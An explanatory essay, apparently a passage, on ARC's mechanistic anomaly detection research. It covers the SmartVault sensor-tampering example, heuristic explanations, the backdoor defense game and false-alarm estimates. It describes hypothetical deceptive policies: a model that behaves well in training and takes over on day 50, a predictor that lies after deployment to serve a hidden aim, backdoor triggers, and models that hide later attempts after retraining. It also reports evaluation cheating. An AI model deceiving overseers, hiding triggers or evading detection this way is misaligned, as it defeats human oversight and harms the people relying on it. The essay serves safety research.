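# Whether Explanations of Good Training Behavior Would Expose a Deceptive Mechanism

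## What it means for a model to act for the normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to catch an AI system whose outputs look fine but are produced in the wrong way. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu worked on it in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on AI safety. The method would start by finding an explanation of why the system behaves well on examples that people trust. A test would then check whether that explanation also covers each new output and raise an alarm if it didn't, even if nobody could find a fault in the output. Much of the interest in the method comes from the fear that a system might behave well only as long as misbehaving would not benefit it.

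### Good outputs and their causes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and a big model has billions or trillions of weights. Developers run the network on many examples while a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, toward values that would have scored better. The range of situations those examples come from is called the training distribution. Deployment comes after training, when people use the model in practice on inputs that developers didn't choose.

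Training scores outputs, so it doesn't favor either of two networks that give the same answers by different internal routes. Researchers also often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This usually does no harm, but Xu described the worrying case in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), in which an AI keeps checking whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always "no" and the AI does its job, but some time after deployment the answer is "yes".

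In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. A deceptive policy behaves well in training because doing so serves some different aim, and it stops when it expects to get away with misbehaving. It gives the same output as an honest model on every training example, so a perfect training record is equally good evidence for both.

More tests would help if the policy could not tell a test from deployment, but the international report notes that models now more commonly do. Christiano goes further in *Returning to ARC*, arguing that current systems are fully aware of being evaluated, and that a hypothetical AI whose only aim was wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. He does not report having found such an AI. There is clearer evidence that a good result can have a bad cause. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*,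 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model could seem to complete a difficult task when it had in fact exploited the task or its environment.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so the owner has an AI system do it.

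The core of that system is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search program then evaluates many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best.

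This works for simple plans, because a person can follow what the actuators are doing. A powerful search will also find plans too complicated for anyone to follow. Some of these stop the thief, while others let the thief leave a fake on the pedestal or make the camera keep showing a diamond that has been stolen. They all get the same rating, because the rating depends only on the footage. ARC uses the term "sensor tampering" for the second kind of outcome, where the measurements look good but the actual situation is not.

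Christiano and his coauthors favor installing more cameras, perhaps including some that watch each other, but they don't rely on this. They think it may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and they dislike a situation in which the owner needs ever more sensors to guard the diamond against the owner's own security system.

Their alternative starts from the observation that a predictor must account for tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show. The information the owner wants is therefore already in the model's internal states, though not in the footage it outputs. The problem of extracting it is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

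One could add a reporter to the predictor, a component trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal state into human terms, which is what the owner wants. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. As long as people get the training questions right, the two reporters agree on all of them. They first disagree when a plan is good enough to fool a person, which is when the owner needs the answer. The reporter therefore has the same problem it was meant to solve, because its right answers in training don't reveal which method it uses.

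### Two answers to "why did it predict that?"

In late 2022, Christiano described a different approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would study why the predictor keeps forecasting footage of a diamond, instead of training a model to answer questions about the diamond.

That "why" has two kinds of answer. The first is that developers trained the model to match reality, and in reality diamonds tend to stay where they are. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation because it appeals to what the training was for. The second, which he calls the mechanistic explanation, ignores the model's history and uses its weights to explain why this computation produces this pattern on these inputs. Such an explanation is available in principle because the weights "screen off" the training process, meaning that a model with given weights computes the same thing however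 it got them.

The pattern is also worth explaining because it is very specific. A picture of a diamond is an arrangement of millions of pixels. Several cameras show the diamond from consistent angles, and it keeps its shape and position over time. Different predictors could predict this pattern in different ways. A crude one might model the world as objects whose properties persist. A subtler one might model light bouncing off atoms, so that the diamond staying in place is a complicated consequence of physics.

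The teleological answer is no use for catching deception, because an honest model and a deceptive policy may have gone through the same training on the same examples, in which case the answer is the same for both. Any difference between them would be in the mechanism, the internal chain of causes by which the model produces a given output.

The proposal is to collect a clean set of training examples, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and people know, or are willing to assume, that it really did, and then to find the mechanistic explanation for the model's predictions on that set. The mechanism this explanation describes is the normal reason. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for some new plan, the next step is to check whether the normal reason accounts for this prediction too. It does if the cameras will show a diamond because light is reflecting off a diamond,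 but ARC expects that it will not if they will show one because a thief has rigged them.

Christiano also defines the task in general terms, without referring to the vault or to deception. Let $f$ be the model combined with some score of its output, for instance how safe the diamond appears. On the clean set $D$, $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Given a new input $x^*$, the task in mechanistic anomaly detection is to determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from new ones.

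Recent work has kept the basic wording. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether an output arises from mechanisms consistent with a "trusted set", another name for a clean set, or from mechanisms absent from it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC describes a tool for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". The researcher says that nobody has yet turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it on hold while it works on explaining why models perform well. The definition leaves much unspecified, especially what it takes for a reason to "explain" part of $f$, which any formal test has to settle.

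### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older. Xu gave Filan the example of a widget factory whose owner can't say what a bad widget is but knows that the average one is good. So the factory measures every widget and holds back any that lie several standard deviations from the average on a couple of measurements. With an AI model, the same procedure would flag strange inputs or outputs.

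A model can process an unusual input with its normal mechanism. Suppose a model learned to add during training, and a user then gives it two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them with the algorithm it learned, Xu would not want an alarm, even though the input is an outlier.

A model can also produce an ordinary output for an unusual reason. Suppose a language model writing a story has put one event at 12:03 and now puts the next at 12:04. Normally it does so because it represents the events as a minute apart. But in one story, the second event is due almost exactly 24 hours after the first. The model writes the same sentence, but a different chain of causes produces it. Christiano's 2022 note lists this among several pairs of mechanisms that researchers could use to test detectors on existing models. Neither mechanism is sinister, but a working detector would still flag the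 second if the clean set contained only examples of the first.

Both examples depend on a sense of when a model is "doing the same thing", which Xu himself called vague and handwavy in the interview. The proposal relies heavily on this sense, and ARC tries to make it precise using the notion of an explanation.

### Explaining without proving

The strictest explanation of a network's behavior would be a mathematical proof that its weights lead to that behavior. ARC regards this as unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof has to account for every way the network's parts might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behavior.

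Testing, the usual substitute, has a different shortcoming. It can show how a circuit behaves without showing what in the circuit is responsible. Suppose someone runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, grant that this is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, stronger than the kind of argument they are looking for would give. But the test would come out the same if someone had rewired the circuit to give the same outputs in a way no one could understand.

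ARC instead wants a heuristic explanation, which derives the behavior from the weights and the inputs, as a proof would, but does not have to rule out hidden structure. It gives a best guess that assumes there is no such structure until somebody points some out, and a further argument can overturn that guess.

The main rule for making such guesses is the presumption of independence. If you know how likely A is and how likely B is, and you know nothing about how they are related, treat them as unrelated and multiply. Prime numbers make a good small example. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. How often are a number and the number two above it both prime? With no information about a link, the guess is 1/9 times 1/9, or somewhat more than one time in a hundred, so there should be about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. (There are four. Part of the discrepancy has a reason,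 because if one number is an odd prime then the other is odd as well and has a better chance of being prime. The rest looks like luck.)

If we ask the same question about a number and its immediate successor, the same multiplication again gives an estimate of about one pair in that stretch. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and once we notice this, the estimate drops to zero. The original estimate was still the right guess for someone who hadn't noticed the link.

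A computation can contain links of the same sort. ARC's post describes a small circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. Its last step is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one of the two signals entering it is TRUE. If those signals were unrelated coin flips, the gate would output TRUE three quarters of the time. But the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, which would be an absurd coincidence if the signals were unrelated. The result is unsurprising once we know that one half of the circuit computes exactly the opposite of the other half, so one of the two signals is always TRUE. This explanation amounts to a proof, though ARC does not expect that in general. An explanation of why a model behaves well on a clean set would also list links inside the network that make its good behavior unsurprising, but the list would be vastly longer.

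*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes some progress on the underlying technique. It shows that one can estimate the average output of a wide multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, with random weights more efficiently by reasoning from its weights than by running it on random inputs. But a network with random weights has not learned anything, so it has no good behavior to explain and no deceptive policy behind it.

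ARC hopes that if the technique matures and someone finds a heuristic explanation for a trained model's good record, a deceptive act would not fit that explanation. But the model may have been a deceptive policy from the start, and then the explanation would account for a deceptive policy behaving well. The question is whether that explanation would fail to cover the model's behavior when it turns on its users while its outputs still look good.

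## The case that a deceptive act would break the explanation

Christiano and Xu both hoped that an explanation of a model's good behavior would fail when the model betrayed its users. Any such explanation has to rely on particular facts about how the model arrives at its outputs. They argue that a betrayal changes at least one of those facts, even if the output looks the same. The argument is easiest to follow for a theft, which can be described without guessing at a machine's motives.

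### A perfect replica

The diamond in the vault normally looks undisturbed because its atoms hardly move between video frames. Christiano's 2022 note for the Alignment Research Center describes a robber who replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. Every pixel still matches, but now because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in nearly the same way. The usual explanation fails here because it requires the diamond's atoms to stay in place.

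Christiano argues that the old explanation fails even if the robber's replica is exact down to the position of each atom, so that the arrangement is the same before and after the swap. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because each sits in a deep energy well, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and small jolts can't knock it out. The swap was a gigantic jolt, and the arrangement survived it only because somebody had engineered the replica to match, not because the wells were deep.

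The explanation under test describes the predictor's computation, so a theft can break it only if the theft shows up in that computation, as it must if the predictor forecasts the footage correctly. Christiano allows the predictor's concepts to be arbitrarily strange, as long as they produce pictures of stable diamonds. If the predictor fails to foresee the theft, it has made an ordinary mistake, which developers can correct by training on the new data.

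Christiano even says that if a robber found some action after which the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond. In the online discussion of the Alignment Research Center note, Ramana Kumar objected that this makes the approach unfalsifiable, because there can't be a counterexample if "the predictor knows the diamond is gone" just means that the usual explanation no longer applies. Christiano replied that one could look for a model that follows a complex plan to tamper with the sensors even though no heuristic argument distinguishes that plan from the normal reason. He couldn't think of a case where the diamond was gone and the usual explanation still held, and he tentatively believed that there are none, which is weaker than an argument that there can't be any. He said the question would stay open until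 somebody had a satisfactory definition of a heuristic argument.

### A predictor that wants paperclips

Although the robber is an outsider and a deceptive policy is the model itself, Xu thinks the two problems are more alike than people have usually assumed. In both, the model's actions look good because of a different mechanism from the one at work in training. A detector could look for that difference without looking specifically for "deception" or "sensor tampering".

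In Christiano's example, developers train a network to predict videos, but the network chooses whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive, so it does. After deployment, it concludes that some deliberately wrong answers would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips, so it gives those answers.

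The same parts of the network are at work in both periods, and so is the same aim. What differs is where the variation in the answers comes from. A simplified formula makes this easier to see. For an input $x$, let $b(x)$ be the answer the predictor believes, $s(x)$ the answer that would best serve its aim if it lied, and $h(x)$ its decision, which is 1 for honesty and 0 for lying. Its output is then

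$$f(x) = h(x)\,b(x) + (1 - h(x))\,s(x).$$

On the clean set $h$ is always 1, so $f(x) = b(x)$. The answers vary a great deal between videos, but only because the predictor's beliefs do, so an explanation that fixes $h$ at 1 accounts for every training answer. On a new input $x^*$ where the predictor lies, the same explanation gives $b(x^*)$, but the predictor outputs $s(x^*)$. The explanation doesn't account for the difference $s(x^*) - b(x^*)$, which is zero only if the deceptive answer matches the predictor's belief.

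Real networks don't divide neatly into three functions. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center points out that deception, like all cognition, would be found in how a network's components interact rather than in any single component. A monitor that only checked whether an unfamiliar part of the network had become active could therefore miss the change.

Vikrant Varma raised a harder version of the example. Suppose the model's deceptive reasoning is one of the causes of its good answers in training, perhaps because the model has read about anomaly detection. The explanation then already includes deception, so it might seem to cover a lie. Christiano's answer was to let the explanation include the deception. Suppose the model considers whether to tell the truth or do a treacherous turn, and in training always settles on the truth. Replacing that answer with the constant "tell the truth"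 gives a sub-explanation, which keeps some of the full explanation's mechanisms and drops others. This sub-explanation still explains the training behavior, but it doesn't account for the output when the model lies. Christiano would have the detector flag an output as possibly abnormal if even one sub-explanation that is good enough for training fails to account for it, even if the full explanation covers it.

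Christiano's note extends the argument to an honest predictor with no hostile aim, which suspects that it is living in a simulation built to influence predictors like it. It predicts sensibly in ordinary conditions, but at a few key moments it concludes that its simulators are likely to introduce an error and changes its answer accordingly. From outside, this looks the same as a deceptive policy, and Christiano expects the detector to flag it for the same reason, even if nobody had thought of the possibility beforehand.

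### The check on day 50

Filan objected to Xu with the example of a simple deceptive policy. Every day, the model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. Xu added that training might cover only the first 40 days, while the model stays in use until day 60. Each day, the model first checks whether the date is below 50. Filan doubted that day 50 would count as an anomaly, since the model would be carrying out the plan it had had all along.

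Xu's reply starts from what an explanation of the first 40 days would have to include. The model begins by checking whether the date is below 50, and attacks if it isn't. It never attacked in training because the date was below 50 on every training day. Calling it a helpful model doesn't explain this, because its computation contains a branch that ends in an attack. The explanation therefore needs a lemma, an intermediate result that the rest of the argument depends on, stating that the check always came out true during training. It follows that the model never took the attacking branch and that nobody came to harm.

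Without the lemma, a heuristic estimate has no information about how the check comes out. It might put the chance of an attack at 50% each day, or about 20 attacks in 40 days of training. There were none, so the estimate is far too high until it accounts for the dates.

A record of test results needs no lemma, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not count such a record as a mechanistic argument. The researcher at ARC describes the rule as never assuming that behavior you haven't seen looks like behavior you have. It also applies to the model's individual components. Facts about the outside world, such as which dates appeared in the training data, can come from samples, because training has heavily optimized the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, while the world has not been optimized this way.

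On day 50 the check comes out false, so the lemma no longer holds and the explanation that depended on it doesn't cover what the model is doing. The detector raises an alarm, even without information that the other branch leads to an attack. Xu hoped to flag any quantity that was essentially constant in training and then takes a different value, although he saw that a harmless change of year could also raise an alarm. In his reply, he doesn't deny that the plan stayed the same, but he says the plan alone doesn't explain the clean record, because the same plan gives a different result on a different date.

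In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025), another ARC researcher, uses a later version of the example to show why more testing might not be enough. He imagines a model that silently checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet. To catch it from outside, testers would have to convince it that 2032 had arrived. They could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent system would probably notice other details that didn't fit. In principle, the trigger could even be easy to recognize but practically impossible to construct. Some cryptographic functions have a similar property, in that anyone can compute them but nobody knows how to reverse them in a reasonable time.

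Hilton hopes to find the branch by looking inside the model and remove it before 2032. Detection during deployment is easier in one respect, because when the model takes the branch, the input that triggered it is available to examine. Christiano made the same comparison for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a particular trigger. He expected that recognizing a triggering input when it arrives would be radically easier than working out, without such an input, whether a model has a backdoor.

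A capable deceptive policy probably wouldn't rely on a date. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), an ARC paper, describes one that relies on subtle cues that it is in training. The fact that stays constant is then the model's own conclusion that it is being trained, and the paper suggests that a method able to detect the mechanism behind that conclusion should work on deceptive models too. The paper adds that the mechanism might be obfuscated, so that nobody could find it in the weights, but suggests that having the whole training process and the training data may be enough for developers to detect it.

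### Rare betrayals in an unchanging world

Xu divides the problem into a harder half, where deployment brings situations unlike those in training, and an easier half, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Even in the easier half, a model can still betray people if it does so rarely enough. Xu's example is a model that betrays people with a chance of one in a billion. A million training examples would almost certainly not include a betrayal, but in a billion uses you would expect one.

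Here he thinks a crude detector could work by whitelisting every mechanism that appeared in $N$ clean examples and flagging any other. The mechanism behind the betrayal isn't on the list, so the detector flags it the first time it happens. The clean examples also limit how common a betrayal could be. If the model betrayed people five times in a million, the probability of seeing no betrayals in a million examples would be below 1 percent.

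Xu estimates that false alarms happen at a rate of about $1/N$. If we shuffle the $N$ clean examples together with one new, harmless example from the same distribution, each of the $N+1$ is equally likely to be the new one. The new one sets off a false alarm only if no other example shares its mechanism. So if $k$ of the $N+1$ examples have a mechanism to themselves, the chance of a false alarm is $k/(N+1)$. When $N$ is a million and $k$ is 1, that is about one in a million.

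Xu's estimate therefore assumes that $k$ is small, which it might not be. Christiano's note describes an extreme case in which a behavior comes from a billion equally important mechanisms, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. A million clean examples would cover at most a thousandth of those, and the whitelist rule would flag nearly every input. Whether real models resemble this case depends partly on how finely one divides up mechanisms, which nobody has settled. Xu thinks a model that copes with a varied world must be reusing general methods. He and Filan discussed an AI journalist that encounters its first coup. Xu would hope for no alarm if it reports what its cameras show, as it always has. He would want one if it started making things up, or if it pretended out of some allegiance to Russia that a coup there had never happened.

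Human review lowers the false alarm rate, because when people look into an alarm and find it harmless, they add the new mechanism to the whitelist. Suppose $k$ stays at about 1. A detector that never updated its original million examples would raise about 1,000 false alarms over the next billion uses. With updating, the rate after $n$ examples is about $1/n$, so the total is roughly $\ln(1000)$, or about seven. Seven reviews would be very little work for catching a one-in-a-billion betrayal, provided the reviewers can tell which alarm is real.

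### After an alarm

In the vault example, the alarm comes before anyone carries out the plan, so the owner can reject the plan and pick another. A model that acts directly leaves less time. Filan suggested that a detector might catch such a model while it was planning an attack, and Xu agreed that this was one advantage over waiting for harm. Xu added that the harm might never become visible. An AI that had killed everyone else could also have hacked every camera and heartbeat monitor, so a last survivor couldn't tell even with access to every sensor ever made.

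Christiano's note proposes shutting the system down and retraining it on the example that caused the alarm. Xu proposed much the same, although he found what happens next "a bit confusing". In the unchanging world, he imagined people taking their time to decide whether the flagged act was bad, then penalizing the model for it in training.

Christiano thinks this may be inadequate in two cases. In one, even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, as it might if the system were running a power grid. In the other, people know that something unusual happened in the flagged example but can't tell what the model should have done, so they have nothing to train it toward. He says only that some other mechanism would then be necessary. If the model's first hostile act could do irreversible damage, the test would also have to finish before the output took effect.

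Retraining may not solve the problem even when there is time for it. *Returning to ARC* warns that penalizing bad behavior could produce models that try harder to avoid the penalty. Such a model would have a reason to hide its next attempt. The policy that attacked on day 50 might learn to wait until day 70. Developers would then need to explain the new model's good record from scratch, including a lemma about day 70.

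### What the argument takes for granted

If researchers got a detector working, one ARC researcher wrote in 2026, it would cure deceptive alignment, and also reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the way people measure success. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the likeliest outcome was to "just get nothing". If the approach worked at all, he expected it to work in both the unchanging world and the changing one. Christiano's own list of the steps that could each fail overlaps heavily with the premises behind the examples above:

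1. **A clean set.** The day-50 model's first 40 days count as a clean set despite its plan, because it did nothing harmful in them. It is harder to be sure in the vault, where a model that always tries to make the diamond look safe might already have tampered with a camera. Xu's tentative idea is to start from a network with random weights, which can't do anything coherent enough to hack sensors, and ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under the trained policy.

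2. **An explanation that exists and that someone can find.** *Returning to ARC* treats these as separate bets. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one in the end. He puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at less than 50-50. The explanation doesn't have to be readable. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), heuristic arguments could apply even where no compact explanation that a human could understand exists.

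3. **Enough detail.** The explanation has to include the date check itself. One that stopped at "the model does whatever serves its aims" would cover day 50 as well as day 1. Xu told Filan that an account of a rigged vault can't stop at the AI's wish for the diamond to appear, and must go through what its action did to each sensor, though he also called this part of the theory confusing.

4. **A usable test of coverage.** Given a new output, something has to decide whether the explanation still applies. In the day-50 story a person does this by looking at a single check. A large network has an enormous number of internal quantities, many of which will take slightly new values on any input, so the test has to pick out the changes that matter and do it quickly enough to stop the act.

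5. **Tolerable false alarms.** People have to be able to investigate the alarms they get. The $1/N$ estimate gives some reason to expect this in an unchanging world with a modest number of mechanisms. It gives none once deployment brings situations that were never in the training distribution.

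## How the claim has been stated formally

Nobody can prove or refute the claim that a betrayal would fall outside the explanation without defining when an explanation covers an output. The most general attempt is still Christiano's 2022 question of how much of $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the normal reasons, but its key words are informal. ARC has also studied two narrower problems where it is clearer what a detector must find. One is a game about backdoors, and the other compares a fast model with a slow one that people trust.

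### Dividing a score among reasons

Suppose the score $f$ in Christiano's formula rates how safe the diamond looks, from 0 to 10. The clean set averages 6, with lower ratings when the room is dark. A new plan gets 9, three points above average. If good lighting accounts for one of those points, the other two come from something that did not affect ratings in the clean set.

A detector has to recover the separate contributions to the difference, whatever its total size. Thieves who rig the cameras in a dark room could produce footage rated exactly 6, the average. The difference is then zero, but it may consist of −3 for the darkness and +3 for the rigged cameras. The formula alone gives no way to recover those two numbers.

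There may be no single right way to divide the difference. Suppose the score is the product of two internal quantities, both equal to 2 on a typical clean example and both equal to 3 on the new input. The score rises from 4 to 9. Changing either quantity alone would have added 2, so the two separate changes account for four of the five extra points. The last point exists only because both changed, so it isn't clear whether a detector should attribute it to the normal quantity or the unusual one.

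In a 2022 note, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded that real explanations won't separate neatly. At the time, ARC was working on the special case of detecting backdoors in models where covariance propagation accurately predicts how much $f$ varies on the training set. Covariance propagation goes through a network's computation step by step, using the weights to estimate how its internal quantities vary together.

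### The minimum test

To show what a test might look like, Christiano set these interactions aside. Suppose a behavior such as "the diamond looks safe" can occur for $N$ separate reasons that never operate together, and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ on the clean set. Nobody knows which reasons are bad. Some may be, because even a carefully prepared clean set can contain a little tampering, which an accurate explanation of the set would include. But people who prepared the set well may be willing to assume that the bad reasons have a total probability below some small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

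Any set of reasons that accounts for nearly all of the behavior could then be the complete set of good ones. Christiano calls such a set $S$ "plausibly good", meaning that

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

For a new input $x^*$, let $r_k(x^*)$ be the share of the behavior for which reason $k$ is responsible. The test finds the smallest share that any plausibly good set explains:

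$$m(x^*) = \min_{S\ \text{plausibly good}}\ \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x^*).$$

If $m(x^*)$ is low, the new case may have arisen for reasons that nobody has grounds to trust, and the detector flags it. This is a quantitative version of the sub-explanation rule from the paperclip example.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the diamond can look safe for five reasons. A set of these reasons is plausibly good if their probabilities add up to at least 0.999.

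| Why the diamond looks safe | Probability | Total without this reason | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.70 | 0.30 | No |
| A locked door stops the thief | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.0991 | 0.9009 | No |
| The thief gets stuck in an air duct | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | Yes |
| The thief tampers with the cameras | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes |

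If a new plan makes the diamond look safe through tampering, the set without tampering is plausibly good and explains none of the new case, so the minimum is 0 and the detector flags the plan. If a locked door stops the thief, every plausibly good set includes the door, so the minimum is 1 and the detector does not flag the plan.

The thief in the air duct sets off a false alarm, because a plausibly good set can leave out that reason too. This happens four times in 10,000 on inputs like those in the clean set. Tampering happens five times in 10,000, so four of every nine alarms are false.

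Adjusting $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't help here. It has to be at least 0.0005 for a plausibly good set to leave out tampering, and any such value also lets a set leave out the air duct. Separating the two requires a better clean set. If better screening cut the probability of tampering to 0.0001, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.0002 would catch the tampering without flagging the air duct.

Christiano's billion types of object permanence are as much of a problem for this test as for the whitelist. If the types are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, a plausibly good set can leave out any one type, so the detector flags every input, including those exactly like the clean examples.

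He gives two remedies. One is to make $\varepsilon$ small enough. The other is to ask the AI for a distribution of plans in which the diamond looks safe for roughly the usual mixture of reasons, so that people could judge a whole batch of plans together. With the numbers in the table, any plausibly good set explains at least about 99.9% of a batch with the usual mixture. If one plan in ten involved tampering, the set without tampering would explain only 90%.

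He thought situations outside the training distribution would cause much worse false alarms than these, and he sketched a refinement using two sensors to handle them.

The test also depends on limits to what a sub-explanation can be. In the table, each set keeps or drops a reason for all inputs at once. This allows 32 sets, only four of which are plausibly good. If one could instead train a classifier to sort individual cases into explained and unexplained, it could mark every clean example as explained and the new input as unexplained. That classifier would count as plausibly good because it accounts for the whole clean set, so the minimum would be 0 for every new input, however ordinary.

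A different classifier could just as easily mark the new input as explained. Christiano warns that this kind of cherry-picking can always find a plausibly good reason for any given case. He therefore wants sub-explanations to act like terms selected from a sum. A term that accounts for much of the clean set has to stay in, even if someone wants to exclude one input that depends on it.

But a neural network doesn't come with a list of terms, and the result depends on how the list is drawn up. Suppose an analyst splits "nobody tries to steal it" into 1,000 equally likely versions, according to the time of day. Each version has a probability of 0.0007, so a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them. The detector then raises an alarm whenever nobody tries to steal the diamond. Another analyst with the same model and clean set might combine the locked door and the tampering under "the cameras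 show no thief at the pedestal". The combined reason has a probability of 0.2005, so no plausibly good set can leave it out, and the detector misses the tampering.

### When does an explanation explain?

Even with an agreed list, someone has to measure how much of a behavior an explanation accounts for. Christiano's 2022 note mentions causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research, as a possible alternative to heuristic arguments. Causal scrubbing swaps parts of a model's input or computation for others that, according to the explanation, should make no difference. The better the altered model performs, the higher the explanation scores.

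Notes on the blog awestover go through one of Redwood's own examples, in which this procedure rewards a false explanation. A model must judge whether a logical formula has a solution, and half of the formulas do. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Declining to answer always earns 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and sensibly declines in hard ones.

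Suppose somebody claims that the model always gives the correct answer in hard rounds. To test the claim, causal scrubbing replaces each hard round with another input on which, according to the claim, the model would give the same answer. Half of the replacements are other hard rounds, in which the model declines. The other half are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess right, and each of those guesses now earns 10 points. The false explanation therefore gets credit for an average of 5 points in hard rounds, where the real model scores 0.

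*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* needs neither a list of reasons nor an explanation. Its method makes many copies of a model with slightly different weights and records each copy's loss, a measure of its error, on every trusted example and on the new input. Nobody may know the correct answer for the new input, so the method measures the loss against the original model's own answer, $\hat y$. If two losses rise and fall together across the copies, the two inputs probably depend on the same weights. The default score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

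$$\text{score}(x^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x^*, \hat y; w)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ ranges over the altered weights. A low score means that the trusted examples do little to explain the output.

Anyone with the model and some trusted examples can compute this score, which is a considerable improvement on an undefined "normal reason". However, the definition does not specify how low a score must be for an output to count as anomalous.

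The theoretical case for the method also assumes that a hidden mechanism, because it mustn't spoil performance on clean inputs, has to rely on directions in which the weights can change without affecting clean answers. This describes a backdoor separate from the model's ordinary computation, but it applies less well to the predictor that wants paperclips. That predictor's decision to be honest helps produce every clean answer, so changing the weights behind the decision would probably change those answers too.

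### The backdoor game

Backdoors are convenient because whoever plants one knows which outputs come from it, without needing a general theory of reasons. Christiano's 2022 note proposed training a model to perform a task on a clean set and to output large numbers on a separate backdoor set. A detector would then have to work out whether the backdoor was responsible for a given large output. To make this harder, the defender would commit to a detection method before the attacker decided how to insert the backdoor. Christiano thought that if the defender could reliably win, it would be meaningful evidence about researchers' ability to tell mechanisms apart.

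In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Xu and Victor Lecomte turned this idea into a mathematical game. The game uses functions from a class $\mathcal{F}$, each of which takes a string of $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
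3. Having seen the trigger, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, also from $\mathcal{F}$. It has to give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, and it can differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw more random examples of its behavior, then must accept or reject. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is "$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$" if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the attacker, whereas in the minimum test it was a tolerance that the people running the detector chose.

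The order of the moves is essential. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the functions that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others, with all strings equally likely. The attacker picks $f$ before knowing the trigger, so the trigger is almost certainly a string on which $f$ outputs 0. Then $f^*$ has to output 1 there, and the defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input.

If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random string, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a function with a randomly placed 1 and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so no method could distinguish the two cases better than a coin flip.

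The main positive result concerns a defender with unlimited computing power. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the class with a single 1, since no function in that class outputs 1 on two strings. As the VC dimension grows, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

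$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

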